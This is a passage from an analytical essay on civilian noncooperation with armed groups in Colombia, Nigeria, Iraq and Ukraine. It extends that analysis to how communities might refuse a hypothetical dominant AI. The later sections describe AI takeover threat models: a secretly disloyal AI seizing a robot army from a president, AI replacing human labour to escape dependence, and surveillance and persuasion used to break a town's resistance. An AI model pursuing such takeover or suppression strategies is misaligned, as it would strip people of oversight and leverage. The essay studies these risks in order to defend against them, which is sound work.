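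This is good evidence, from a country whose institutions are very different from Colombia's juntas, that the ability to mobilise people gives a community bargaining power. But the Ivorian leaders bargained by offering cooperation as well as threatening to withdraw it, and a peace community has no cooperation to offer. Foreign troops also separated the government from the rebels for much of the war, which gave the rebels time to plan and a reason to keep people content. Even when rebels govern responsively, people may not be safe. A chief may persuade the rebels to lower a market tax while his opponents in the same town remain in danger.

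### Neighbourhoods that stayed out of communal violence

Jana Krause's work comes closer to measuring lives saved. She studied communal wars in the Nigerian city of Jos and around Ambon in eastern Indonesia. In a communal war, armed groups from different ethnic or religious communities fight one another. Local politics and economic grievances drove much of the fighting in both places, though outsiders often described the conflicts simply as Christians against Muslims.

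*Non-Violence and Civilian Agency in Communal War* (2017), Krause's article on Jos, compares two nearly adjacent neighbourhoods with similar ethnic, religious and economic profiles. People were killed in one, but the other prevented killings. Krause argues that geography, demography and outside intervention do not adequately explain the difference, but that the residents' own efforts do. Her wider study, *Resilient Communities* (2018), draws on more than 200 interviews with residents, community leaders and former fighters, and on a record of violent events taken from local newspapers. Courtright (2020), reporting on a talk Krause gave at Columbia University, writes that such efforts saved hundreds of people in the two countries.

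Krause's comparison in Jos resembles Arjona's in Viotá but has the advantage of measuring whether people were killed. Former fighters can also say more about an attack that never happened than the residents who expected it can. But Krause chose the neighbourhoods knowing which had stayed peaceful, and two places are too few to show how often such efforts fail.

In communal violence, the likely attackers may include a community's own young men, so its leaders have to control people at home as well as turn away armed outsiders. A mob that gives up may not return for years, whereas the guerrillas or paramilitaries in a Colombian valley come back every week with new demands. Krause's cases are therefore stronger evidence that neighbours can prevent a massacre than that they can keep refusing a group that means to rule them.

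### Mosul under the Islamic State

The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, demanded more than almost any armed group in Colombia. In Mosul, the largest city it held, it ran the courts, rewrote the school curriculum, collected taxes, and regulated prayer, clothing and smoking. It told the city's Christians to convert, pay a special tax, leave or die, and nearly all of them left. It soon restricted departures, so other residents could not easily leave, which is the most common alternative to obeying.

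People still refused some things. Many parents kept their children out of school. In the summer of 2014, residents told reporters that a crowd had linked arms around the city's leaning medieval minaret and that the fighters who had come to destroy it had left. In Gao, Mali, which also came under jihadist rule, hundreds of people demonstrated against the destruction of ancient tombs and a ban on football. In Arjona's terms, these were acts of partial resistance.

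The Islamic State needed local teachers, doctors and engineers, and used threats to keep them at work. For about a year it also benefited from the salaries that the Iraqi government kept paying to government employees in the occupied city. But it could do without many residents, because it brought in fighters and police from abroad and had income from oil and confiscated property.

The group was also less afraid of a reputation for cruelty than the FARC was. In August 2014 the Sheitat, a tribe in eastern Syria, took up arms against the Islamic State, which killed hundreds of them and publicised the executions. Their fate shows that, for the Islamic State, killing much of a community had few of the drawbacks Arjona lists and could even be useful as a warning to others. Because the Sheitat were armed, it does not show what the group would have done to a peaceful village.

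Refusal in Mosul did not end the Islamic State's rule. Iraqi forces and a coalition led by the United States retook the city in July 2017, after nine months of fighting that killed thousands of civilians. The crowd of 2014 had saved the minaret for three years, but could not protect it once the Islamic State expected to lose the city. The group blew up the minaret shortly before its defeat there.

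### Officials and teachers in occupied Kherson

Russian troops captured Kherson, a regional capital in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Residents filled the main square to protest. Within weeks soldiers were breaking up the gatherings with tear gas, stun grenades and gunfire, and by May large demonstrations had stopped. The mayor, Ihor Kolykhaiev, kept the city's services running but refused to work for the occupation. The Russians installed another mayor in April and detained Kolykhaiev in June.

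Teachers could refuse less publicly. When the occupation authorities ordered schools to reopen in September with the Russian curriculum, many teachers refused to return, and some secretly taught Ukrainian lessons online. The authorities threatened staff and parents and brought in teachers from Russia and Crimea. Refusing to teach could therefore deprive the occupiers of experienced staff and a show of consent, but it could not keep every school closed.

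Most people in Kherson wanted the Ukrainian army to return, and some sent it information about Russian positions. By the definitions used here, they were refusing one armed actor while supporting another. This gave the occupiers a military reason to treat any refusal as a sign of hostility, and they detained and tortured many residents. Teachers in Kherson also had a reason to refuse that the villagers of San José never had. Ukraine had made it a crime to teach the occupier's curriculum, so a teacher who expected her own government to return could be risking prosecution by obeying the occupiers.

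The occupation of the city ended in November 2022 because Ukrainian forces had struck the bridges across the Dnipro and made it too difficult to supply the Russian troops there. Until then, refusal had made the administration harder to staff and less convincing to outsiders. It is unclear whether refusal saved lives. Public protest exposed people to arrest, while staying at home without a job was safer for those who had savings or were still paid by Kyiv. The occupation lasted about eight months, too short a time to know how many people would have kept refusing once their money ran out.

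### Killings of community leaders in Colombia

Colombians call people who head juntas, indigenous councils, unions, peasant associations and similar organisations "social leaders". Few of them lead communities that refuse every armed group, but they do the work that organised refusal requires, so their deaths indicate how dangerous that work is.

| President | Leaders killed | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
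| Juan Manuel Santos (from the peace accord, November 2016, to August 2018) | 330 | 165 |
| Iván Duque (August 2018 to August 2022) | 852 | 213 |
| Gustavo Petro (August 2022 to August 2026) | 705 | 176 |

According to González Perafán and Restrepo, 199 of the 705 victims under Petro, or 28 percent, were *comunal* leaders, the category that includes the heads of juntas. Another 110 were indigenous leaders. González Perafán and Restrepo describe such killings as attacks on whole organisations, because the survivors become afraid to lead and joint projects stop.

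Other counts differ. El Universal's *Asesinatos de líderes sociales golpean a 432 municipios de Colombia, según Indepaz* (2026) reported in August that 1,978 leaders had been killed since 2016. That is 91 more than the three presidents' totals combined, perhaps because it includes the months of 2016 before the accord. The most recent official figures come from the national ombudsman. El Espectador's *Defensoría del Pueblo alerta por líderes asesinados* (2026) reported on 24 November that the ombudsman had recorded the killings of 113 social leaders, 29 women leaders and 14 signatories of the peace accord in the first ten months of the year. The ombudsman's total since 2016 was more than 1,800 leaders.

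On average, about 17 percent fewer leaders were killed each year under Petro than under Duque, but Colombians in general did not become safer. Massacres rose from 79 to 90 a year, and the number of people displaced each year more than doubled, largely because the ELN and FARC dissidents fought over Catatumbo, a region near the Venezuelan border. González Perafán and Restrepo do not claim that any government's policy caused these changes.

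A fall in leaders' deaths is also ambiguous. An armed group may kill fewer leaders because it has accepted the juntas' independence, or because it has already frightened the leaders into obedience. To tell which from the national figures, a researcher would also need to know how many leaders there were, which of them had defied an armed group, and what happened to those who gave in.

### The state's duty to protect

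Some people object to praising communities for protecting themselves, because protecting citizens is the state's job. An official who has read about resilient villages may fund a workshop instead of a murder investigation, since a programme like ComunPaz costs far less than a police post or a working court. Praise can also shift blame onto a village, so that after a massacre people ask why the village was not better organised.

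The objection is stronger where the state has contributed to the danger. *Informe anual 2025* (2026), by Somos Defensores, a Colombian programme that supports human rights defenders, recorded 874 attacks on defenders and held the state responsible through omission, disorder and connivance. Connivance is the most serious of these charges. A state that arrived late can still praise villagers for managing without it, but if its soldiers worked with the killers, it is praising them for surviving harm it helped cause.

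Researchers can reply that describing what people do when nobody protects them does not excuse anyone from the duty to protect them. The villagers rarely see self-protection as a substitute for justice. The members of San José went to court and demanded investigations for years before they broke with the state. Telling them to wait for proper protection would have been useless in 1997, when soldiers were taking part in the attacks.

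González Perafán and Restrepo recommend that the government support juntas, indigenous authorities, Afro-Colombian councils and peasant associations. They also recommend that it act faster on the ombudsman's early warnings and bring courts, schools and health care to the worst-affected areas. The two aims fit together in most places, since a junta can raise the alarm sooner if it knows someone will respond.

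The state's duty to protect a community can conflict with the community's wish to keep the state's forces away. More soldiers may make one village safer but turn another into a target, so the state cannot meet this duty just by sending troops everywhere. It can still prosecute people who kill residents, end its own forces' dealings with the killers, and ask residents what protection they would accept. These steps do not require residents to cooperate with any armed force, and residents could not take them on their own.

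## What a dominant AI would need from people

A dominant AI is an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that can punish people for refusing its demands and that no human institution can overrule. A company's chatbot does not qualify, because its owner or a court can have it shut down. A dictator with an army of obedient robots does not qualify either, because a human gives the orders. No dominant AI exists, so the evidence is indirect and comes from arguments about states and coups, tests of robots, and disputes over data centres.

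Colombian villages had leverage over an armed group only if it needed something from them that it could not easily get elsewhere. A dominant AI would not need food. It would need recruits only if machines could not do the fighting, and informers only if it could not learn enough from cameras and phones. It would need electricity, chips, and people or machines to maintain both, and it would need people not to interfere.

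Non-interference is difficult to withhold through noncooperation. A villager who refuses to feed a fighter deprives him of a meal, but a person who stays quietly at home takes nothing from a ruler who only wanted her to stay there. To deprive the ruler of anything, she would have to act, perhaps by cutting a cable, which is sabotage rather than noncooperation.

### States that live off their citizens

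*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that elections may be a less important reason for governments to pay attention to their citizens than the fact that states cannot function without them. Citizens keep the economy and the administration running, pay taxes and serve in the army. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Dictatorships can ignore more of the public, but even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. This applies the dependence theory of power to the growth of modern states.

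AI could weaken a government's dependence on its citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, they will also generate most of the tax revenue, and a government will lose little when its citizens stop earning. If machines patrol the streets, no officer can refuse an order to fire, and the government no longer has to worry about angering its police officers' families. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws, which now relies on the judgement of human officials. All this could happen without anyone planning it, as when a ministry automates its tax office to save money or a country automates its army to keep up with its rivals.

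Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives mainly off oil or other resources and so needs taxpayers less. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent heavily on their citizens. Whether a government with oil money treats people well or badly, they have less power to make it change course. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that developed while a state needed its people can survive for decades after the need shrinks.

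Sharing out the profits of AI would not restore people's leverage. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people might live comfortably, but they would depend on the government for money and it would no longer need their taxes. In 1997 the paramilitaries had to keep men on the road below San José for nine months to stop food reaching the village, whereas a ruler who paid everyone's income could do similar harm by cancelling payments.

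This argument is weakest where it assumes that people who are needed will be treated well. Slaveholders needed labour badly and used violence to get it. The Islamic State needed Mosul's doctors, so it threatened them to keep them at work. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold what is needed and survive. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that even cruel rulers faced some limit, because societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. That limit would not apply to a ruler that could run everything with machines.

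In their most extreme scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. People would then be worse off than villagers whose labour an armed group doesn't need, because they would be occupying something the ruler wanted. The peasants of Urabá were in that position when the paramilitaries wanted them off the land.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse orders

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to overthrow a government, including a democratic one. At present a coup needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to run the country afterwards, and either group can refuse.

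In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers do not want to fight one another and will join whichever side they expect to win. Coup plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, more soldiers believe them and join, until they have in fact won. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest do not know how many of their colleagues object to the coup.

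A coup that succeeds within the military can still fail later, because the new rulers need a working country. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent became so widespread that the military handed power back to a more democratic government.

Advanced AI could remove both obstacles. A ruler does not have to persuade robots that obey him that he is winning. Davidson thinks the secret loyalty of 10 percent of the machines would be enough for the plotters, as long as the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Afterwards, the rulers could use AI systems to replace strikers and disobedient officials, and eventually their own supporters too. La Boétie's tyrant had to keep six thousand dependents content, any of whom might turn on him, but a ruler with loyal machines could dismiss them all.

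Davidson and his co-authors do not think this is inevitable. Their scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems that existed when they published their report in April 2025, and some also require governments to use it widely in their armies and ministries. They recommend training AI systems to follow the law, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. If these measures worked, a military robot might refuse an illegal order as a conscript can now. But citizens would depend on the robot's designers, and could not win it over by talking to it in the street.

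### What changes when the AI rules for itself

Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with human rulers who use AI, and only part of their argument applies to an AI that takes power for itself. The part about replacement applies fully, because a striking power-station worker loses his leverage if a machine can do his job, whether a human or an AI controls the machine.

Loyalty would be a different problem for a dominant AI than for a human usurper, who has to make sure that the machines obey him. If the AI consisted of many systems, they would have to keep working together. That might be easy for copies of one model and harder for systems that rival companies had trained for different purposes. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that a coup would be harder to start if AI systems were as diverse as people.

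An AI would also start from a weaker position than a president, who already has legal authority over the army. It would probably need people to give it control of weapons, factories or computer networks, unless it could break into them. Davidson describes how a human coup might lead to an AI takeover. A president gives an AI control of a robot army, believing the AI is loyal, and uses the army to seize power. The AI has only appeared loyal, and later takes power from him. Ordinary people might be able to refuse during the president's coup, while he still needed some of them, but not after the AI's.

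Human rulers and their soldiers usually have ties to the people they rule. Some fighters in Samaniego held back because they had relatives and friends in the villages. An AI would have no relatives there, though its developers might have managed to give it some concern for people. If so, it might tolerate refusal because it thought tolerance was right. That could protect a community very well but would give it no leverage.

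### Power, chips and repairs

The strongest reason to doubt that an AI could do without people is that it runs on physical equipment. Its chips sit in data centres that need constant electricity and cooling, and technicians have to replace parts that fail. Power stations need fuel, spare parts and crews, and power lines need repair after storms. Most of the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only one firm, in the Netherlands, sells. As long as people do this work, a dominant AI would depend on them more than the FARC ever depended on any one village.

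Some of these workers could put pressure on it sooner than others. If power-station crews stopped work, a data centre might last a few days on its backup generators, but hospitals and homes would lose electricity too. Chip-factory workers could strike without cutting off anyone's electricity, but the chips already in use would run for years. The workers who are hard to replace are also a small minority, so a ruler could concentrate its bribes and threats on them. Most people do nothing that keeps a data centre running, and their refusal would matter only if these workers joined them.

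The dependence would last only until robots could do the work. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a robot model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented as the company's most capable for turning images and instructions into movement. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that this was a proof of concept and that DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved.

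The trial shows that a humanoid can do a useful job in a working factory, but not that a factory could run without people. If a repair took 20 steps and a robot got each one right 96 percent of the time, it would complete the whole repair only 44 percent of the time if it could not correct its mistakes. Real robots can often try again, but someone has to step in when a robot drops a part out of its reach.

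Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a wider test, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the next best in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

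These results suggest that robots will be able to do orderly work, with known parts in known places, well before they can handle soft or awkwardly shaped things. Swapping a standard server for an identical one in a data centre is orderly work, but repairing a flooded substation is not. Neither the factory trial nor the simulation tested such repairs, or weeks of work without human help.

The pace of improvement matters at least as much as the present level. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground also reports that relative capability grew more than ninefold in those three months, but this figure is based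 on the odds of beating an older system called π0, which reached 104 to 1 in November. A ninefold rise to those odds means going from winning about 92 percent of comparisons to 99 percent.

Playground found that robots were still slow and that most tasks with real robots remained unsolved. It also projects that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. This one-year projection is based on only three months of progress. But anyone relying on AI's dependence on people for physical work should expect that dependence to shrink quickly, and some of it may disappear within a few years.

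An AI would not be fully independent of people until machines also built the robots and mined and refined the materials for them. Cheap robots could weaken workers' leverage well before then. The Forethought report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also says that building robots able to match people at every task would take significant technical progress. Workers may still win concessions if they can do something no robot can, but those competing with a $1-an-hour machine can win very little, even if they still have their jobs.

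An AI that understood how much it depended on technicians and chip engineers would have a reason to be patient. While it still needed them, it could treat them well and encourage them to build more robots. People would have the most leverage during this period, but they would have little obvious reason to use it.

### When resistance costs the ruler less

The earlier inequality for a guerrilla commander can show what happens when a ruler needs people less. Broad rule was worth 10 to the commander, limited rule was worth 6, and resistance reduced his payoff by 12. He therefore chose limited rule once q, the chance that the villagers would resist together, passed one in three.

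Suppose the ruler is now an AI that has replaced most of the work people did for it, so that resistance lowers its payoff by 3 instead of 12. Without resistance, broad rule still brings 4 more than limited rule. For the AI to prefer limited rule, the chance of resistance would have to be greater than 4/3, which is impossible. Even if everyone in the village were certain to resist, the AI would get 10 − 3 = 7 from broad rule and 6 from limited rule, so it would choose broad rule. Better councils, stronger norms and braver leaders could raise q to 1, but the AI would still choose broad rule.

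This calculation changes only the cost of resistance, but an AI that no longer needed people's labour might also gain less from ruling them. It may have little reason, for example, to regulate their marriages and haircuts. Suppose broad rule were worth only 2 to it and limited rule 1. The difference would be 1, so with a resistance cost of 3 it would choose limited rule once the chance of resistance passed one in three, the same threshold as the commander's. Independence from people therefore does not automatically lead to broad rule.

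Which version is more realistic depends on the AI's goal. If it regards people as a possible threat, broad rule is valuable because it stops them from organising. If it wants their land or electricity, the inequality leaves out the most important choice, which is whether to remove them. Arjona's commander decides how to rule people who will stay where they are. The chance of resistance might still deter the AI from removing people, but only if the losses from resistance would outweigh the value of the land.

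### Towns that turned data centres away

Even if AI still needs people and places, a single refusal achieves little when others will supply the same thing. Local disputes over data centres in the United States show this. They differ from noncooperation in a war because the developers were companies subject to the law, and the residents who objected could do so safely. But like a village deciding whether to let an armed group in, each place controlled something an outsider wanted.

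In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. The vote denied the developer the city water it had planned to use for cooling, but did not stop the project. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a design that needed far less water. In December, state regulators approved an agreement to supply the data centre with electricity.

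That October, Microsoft dropped a plan to build a data centre in Caledonia, a village in Wisconsin, after residents objected. The village board had not yet voted on the rezoning the company needed. Microsoft said it would look for another site in the region. In January 2026 the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant, where the company was already building, approved its plans for 15 more data centres. These show how little computing capacity the region lost, though they were not necessarily a replacement for the one in Caledonia. The refusal still succeeded for the people of Caledonia, because they had wanted to keep the data centre out of their village, not to stop Microsoft from building any.

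The board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre in September 2025. The developer and the landowners sued. The township had the legal power to refuse but could not afford a long court case, so it settled within weeks and allowed the project to go ahead. OpenAI and Oracle then announced that the site would be part of Stargate, their programme of very large data centres.

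It is hard to block something that many places can provide. Suppose a developer has ten possible sites, each in a different community, and each community has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is about an 89 percent chance that at least one will accept. The odds change if the communities act together, or if a state or national government refuses on behalf of all of them.

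Farmland with a power line nearby is easy to find, so a refusal like Caledonia's mainly affects where a company builds and how long it takes. Advanced chip factories are much harder to replace. A refusal by their engineers could limit an AI far more than one by a hundred townships, if the engineers acted together and no machine could yet do their work.

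## Conditions for refusing a dominant AI

If a dominant AI still depends on people for some of its physical upkeep, a community that controls something the AI needs could try to withhold it, as Colombian villages withheld food, recruits and information from armed groups. To keep refusing, the community would need much of what those villages needed.

A hypothetical town of 5,000 people lies near a data centre that a dominant AI depends on. The AI asks the town for 40 workers to maintain pumps, cooling units and power equipment, and 120 residents have the skills. It offers good wages and threatens to stop everyone's monthly income payments if the town refuses. At least 81 of the 120 skilled residents must say no for the refusal to work, because the AI needs only 40 to accept. The other 4,880 residents have nothing the AI needs, but they would lose their payments too.

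| Condition | In the Colombian war | Against a dominant AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions that settle disputes without the ruler | Zama's peasant leaders went on judging quarrels under the FARC | Carries over if people still use them |
| Food, water, money and communication that the ruler cannot cut off | San José grew its own food during the roadblocks | Carries over, but few modern towns have them |
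| Private discussion and a way to check accusations | The Carare's leaders met secretly and later vouched for suspects | Private discussion mostly fails; checking accusations is unknown |
| Resistance to persuasion and private offers | Shared norms and strict rules limited dealings with fighters | Partly carries over; long-term effects are unknown |
| Outside allies or rival powers | Churches, foreign volunteers and competing armed groups | Mostly fails |

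### Settling disputes without the ruler

The town would have disputes as soon as it considered refusing. The technicians would be giving up good wages for everyone's sake, so the other residents might pay them from a common fund. Someone would have to decide how much each household owed, and what to do about a technician who took the money and then accepted the job. If residents were used to taking their quarrels to the AI, the AI would end up judging disputes over the fund they had set up to resist it.

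Many people already consult AI about their quarrels. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* presents a May 2026 survey in which 27 percent of American adult internet users had social or emotional interactions with AI. Of these, 53 percent, or about one in seven adult internet users, turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. Thirty percent had used it to think through legal matters.

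*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes users who treated the AI as an authority and seemed to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. But fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions, though the rate was higher on personal subjects.

A man who asks a chatbot about a fence still has to deal with his neighbour, because the chatbot's advice doesn't bind either of them. AI has barely begun to replace judges. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system for two-party construction disputes, with human oversight. The system had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

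One-sided advice can also make a quarrel harder to settle. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user, in 25 percent of conversations where people asked for relationship guidance. Sometimes it agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's side. Anthropic halved the rate in a later model. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic answers were 28 and 10 percent less willing to repair a conflict than those who received franker ones.

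An AI that hears both sides may do much better. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people played an online seller arguing with a buyer over a basketball jersey. AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than human mediators did, and there was weaker evidence that they helped the two sides find a better deal. The experiment suggests why people might stop going to a respected village elder, but it does not show that AI would mediate better than the elder, because the human mediators were novices and the buyer was always an AI.

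The mediators in this experiment could also see how much each side cared about each issue. A dominant AI in that position would learn what residents wanted from one another, much as a guerrilla commander did when he judged their disputes.

The town could keep asking the AI for advice as long as it had another body whose rulings people obeyed when the AI was a party to the dispute. Suppose the town has a panel of five residents that used to hear disputes but has not had a case in three years. People still speak well of the panel, but nobody knows whether they would obey it. In Arjona's terms, the panel may be legitimate without being effective.

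### Supplies the ruler cannot cut off

The people of San José could grow maize and cassava when the paramilitaries blocked their road. The invented town buys its food with electronic payments, which the AI could stop within seconds.

Storing food would be fairly easy. At half a kilogram of grain per person per day, a town of 5,000 people would need 225 tonnes for 90 days, which nine large lorries could carry. Supplying water would be harder, because a well is of little use if its pump runs on electricity that the AI controls. The town would also need cash or a system of written credit, and radios or messengers to replace the phone network.

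These supplies would matter even if the town ended up making a deal. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. Let b be how well off people were before AI, and let δ be the share of this they would lose in a conflict. Their fallback is then:

(1 − δ) × b

Suppose life in the town was worth 100 before AI, and a cut-off would destroy 80 percent of that. Refusing would leave the town with 20, so it might accept a deal worth 30, although it would be much worse off than if the AI had never existed. If stored grain and an independent well reduced the loss to 30 percent, refusing would leave the town with 70, and it could turn that deal down.

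Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about the weaker side. He argues that even a very powerful AI cannot steal what people have not yet produced. If they threaten to produce only enough to live on, an AI that wants more has to pay them in advance. The argument applies well to maintenance, because nobody can seize next month's repairs. But the threat is credible only if people can live on what they produce for themselves, which a town with no farmland or working pump cannot do.

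The outcome would then depend on whether the town's supplies lasted longer than the data centre could operate without repairs. If the data centre could operate for 60 days, a town with supplies for 90 days could outlast it, but a town with supplies for two weeks could not. Stored supplies would not help if workers from another town could arrive the next morning to do the repairs.

A town can prepare for this condition more easily than for the others, because preparing mostly takes money and storage space. But the town would have to start before the AI could block its purchases.

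### Speaking privately and checking accusations

The leaders of the Carare met at night to decide what to do. Each of the 120 technicians would also need to find out whether enough of the others would refuse, but the AI could use phones, cameras and payment records to see who was talking to whom. Leaving their phones at home would only partly help, since the AI could notice that 120 phones had been left behind on the same evening.

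Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems, including ones for surveillance and predictive policing, in countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Russia and China. They report that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching people, and that authorities combined administrative records and used them for law enforcement and political punishment. Because such systems and records already exist, a dominant AI might not have to build much of its own.

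Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, offer a formal model of how people respond to being watched. Each person would like to express a certain level of dissent, δ, from 0 to 1 (this δ has nothing to do with Mohseni's). Each also has a degree of boldness, β, which measures how much they care about acting on their views compared with avoiding punishment. The authority has a tolerance τ, below which it punishes nobody, a severity of punishment ψ, and a level of surveillance ν, also from 0 to 1. If someone expresses dissent at level a, the chance that the authority notices is:

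ν + (1 − ν) × a

Even with no surveillance, then, a very outspoken act will attract attention. As surveillance approaches 1, the authority notices mild acts as well.

Suppose that every offence above the tolerated level brings the same punishment. A sufficiently bold person will express their full dissent if δ is greater than:

(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

Someone whose views are above the tolerated level but below this threshold will censor themselves, expressing only as much dissent as the authority tolerates.

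Now suppose each technician has a boldness of 2, and the AI has a severity of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. We also assume that the technicians' desired levels of dissent are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that only those who openly defy the AI will refuse the job.

| Surveillance (ν) | Dissent needed before a technician defies the AI | Technicians who defy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 64 |
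| 1 | 0.60 | 48 |

The town needs 81 refusals, so it succeeds when there is no surveillance and fails in the other two cases. In those two cases, more of the technicians keep quiet because the AI is more likely to notice them. Their views are the same and the punishment is no harsher.

The pattern changes if the punishment grows with the offence. Under imperfect surveillance, people with moderate views may then say what they think, while those with stronger views tone theirs down. Under perfect surveillance, people censor themselves if their boldness is less than the severity of punishment, regardless of how strong their views are. Cheaper surveillance can therefore silence moderate critics as well as fierce ones.

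Consistent with the model, traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell soon after news of the American government's online surveillance spread in June 2013. Daymude and colleagues cite the drop as self-censorship in response to surveillance alone, because the government had not changed what it tolerated or how it punished people.

They also simulated 100,000 people under an authority that began with moderate policies and adjusted them step by step. When people were bold enough on average, the authority usually came to tolerate their dissent because punishing so many took too many resources. When they were less bold, it suppressed nearly all dissent, and it punished the remaining dissidents severely only after most people had given in. This suggests that the town should refuse early, before many of its technicians get used to complying.

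Two assumptions limit how far this model applies. It assumes that people decide individually, so it cannot show how much a successful secret meeting would help. It also assumes that punishing people takes resources, whereas an AI might stop a thousand income payments as easily as one, in which case a large number of refusers would not deter it.

In the model, the authority also never punishes the wrong person, so the model leaves out false accusations. In the Carare, conciliators had some influence because they knew things about the accused that the commander did not. An AI that had read everyone's messages might make fewer mistakes, which would be safer for innocent people but would leave conciliators with no new information to offer. If the AI's records were wrong, a resident would need someone who could challenge them and be believed.

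Residents would also have to check what they heard about one another. An AI could forge a message showing that a respected technician had accepted a private deal. In a town of 5,000 his neighbours could go and ask him, but people in another town would find it harder to know whom to believe. No community has tried the Carare's method against an AI, so nobody knows whether it would work.

### Persuasion and private offers

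The AI could also try to persuade the technicians to cooperate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions, across 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

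The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from how much information they could provide, and how fast. They made many more checkable claims than the humans, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. An AI limited to short messages at human writing speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The effects also faded, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers questioned again five to ten months later.

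These experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, but in ordinary life that conversation may never happen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure, though a more detailed scale showed a slight shift. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

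Forty percent of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument, and those who did changed their views only a little. They were also more likely than people using the ordinary chatbot to find their chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

In the town, the difference between 1 and 21 percentage points could decide the outcome. Suppose 20 of the 120 technicians want the job from the start. If open conversations won over another 21 percent of the 120, the AI would gain 25 people and have 45 workers, more than it needs. Covert argument would add about one. This is only a rough illustration, because a technician who takes the job could lose his friends, a risk people don't face when they change their opinion about a distant policy.

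A simple way for the technicians to resist the AI's persuasion would be to agree not to discuss the demand with it alone. They could ask for its arguments in writing and read them together, with time to check the claims, so that no technician would have to out-argue it. The Peace Community of San José had similar reasons for keeping its members away from fighters.

But avoiding it may be harder than the experiment suggests. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, whereas a job offer is the kind of thing people ask a chatbot about. In the Elon University survey, 39 percent of those who used AI socially or emotionally had consulted it about their career or education. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following AI's advice on careers, health and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Another experiment, though,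 found that people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice.

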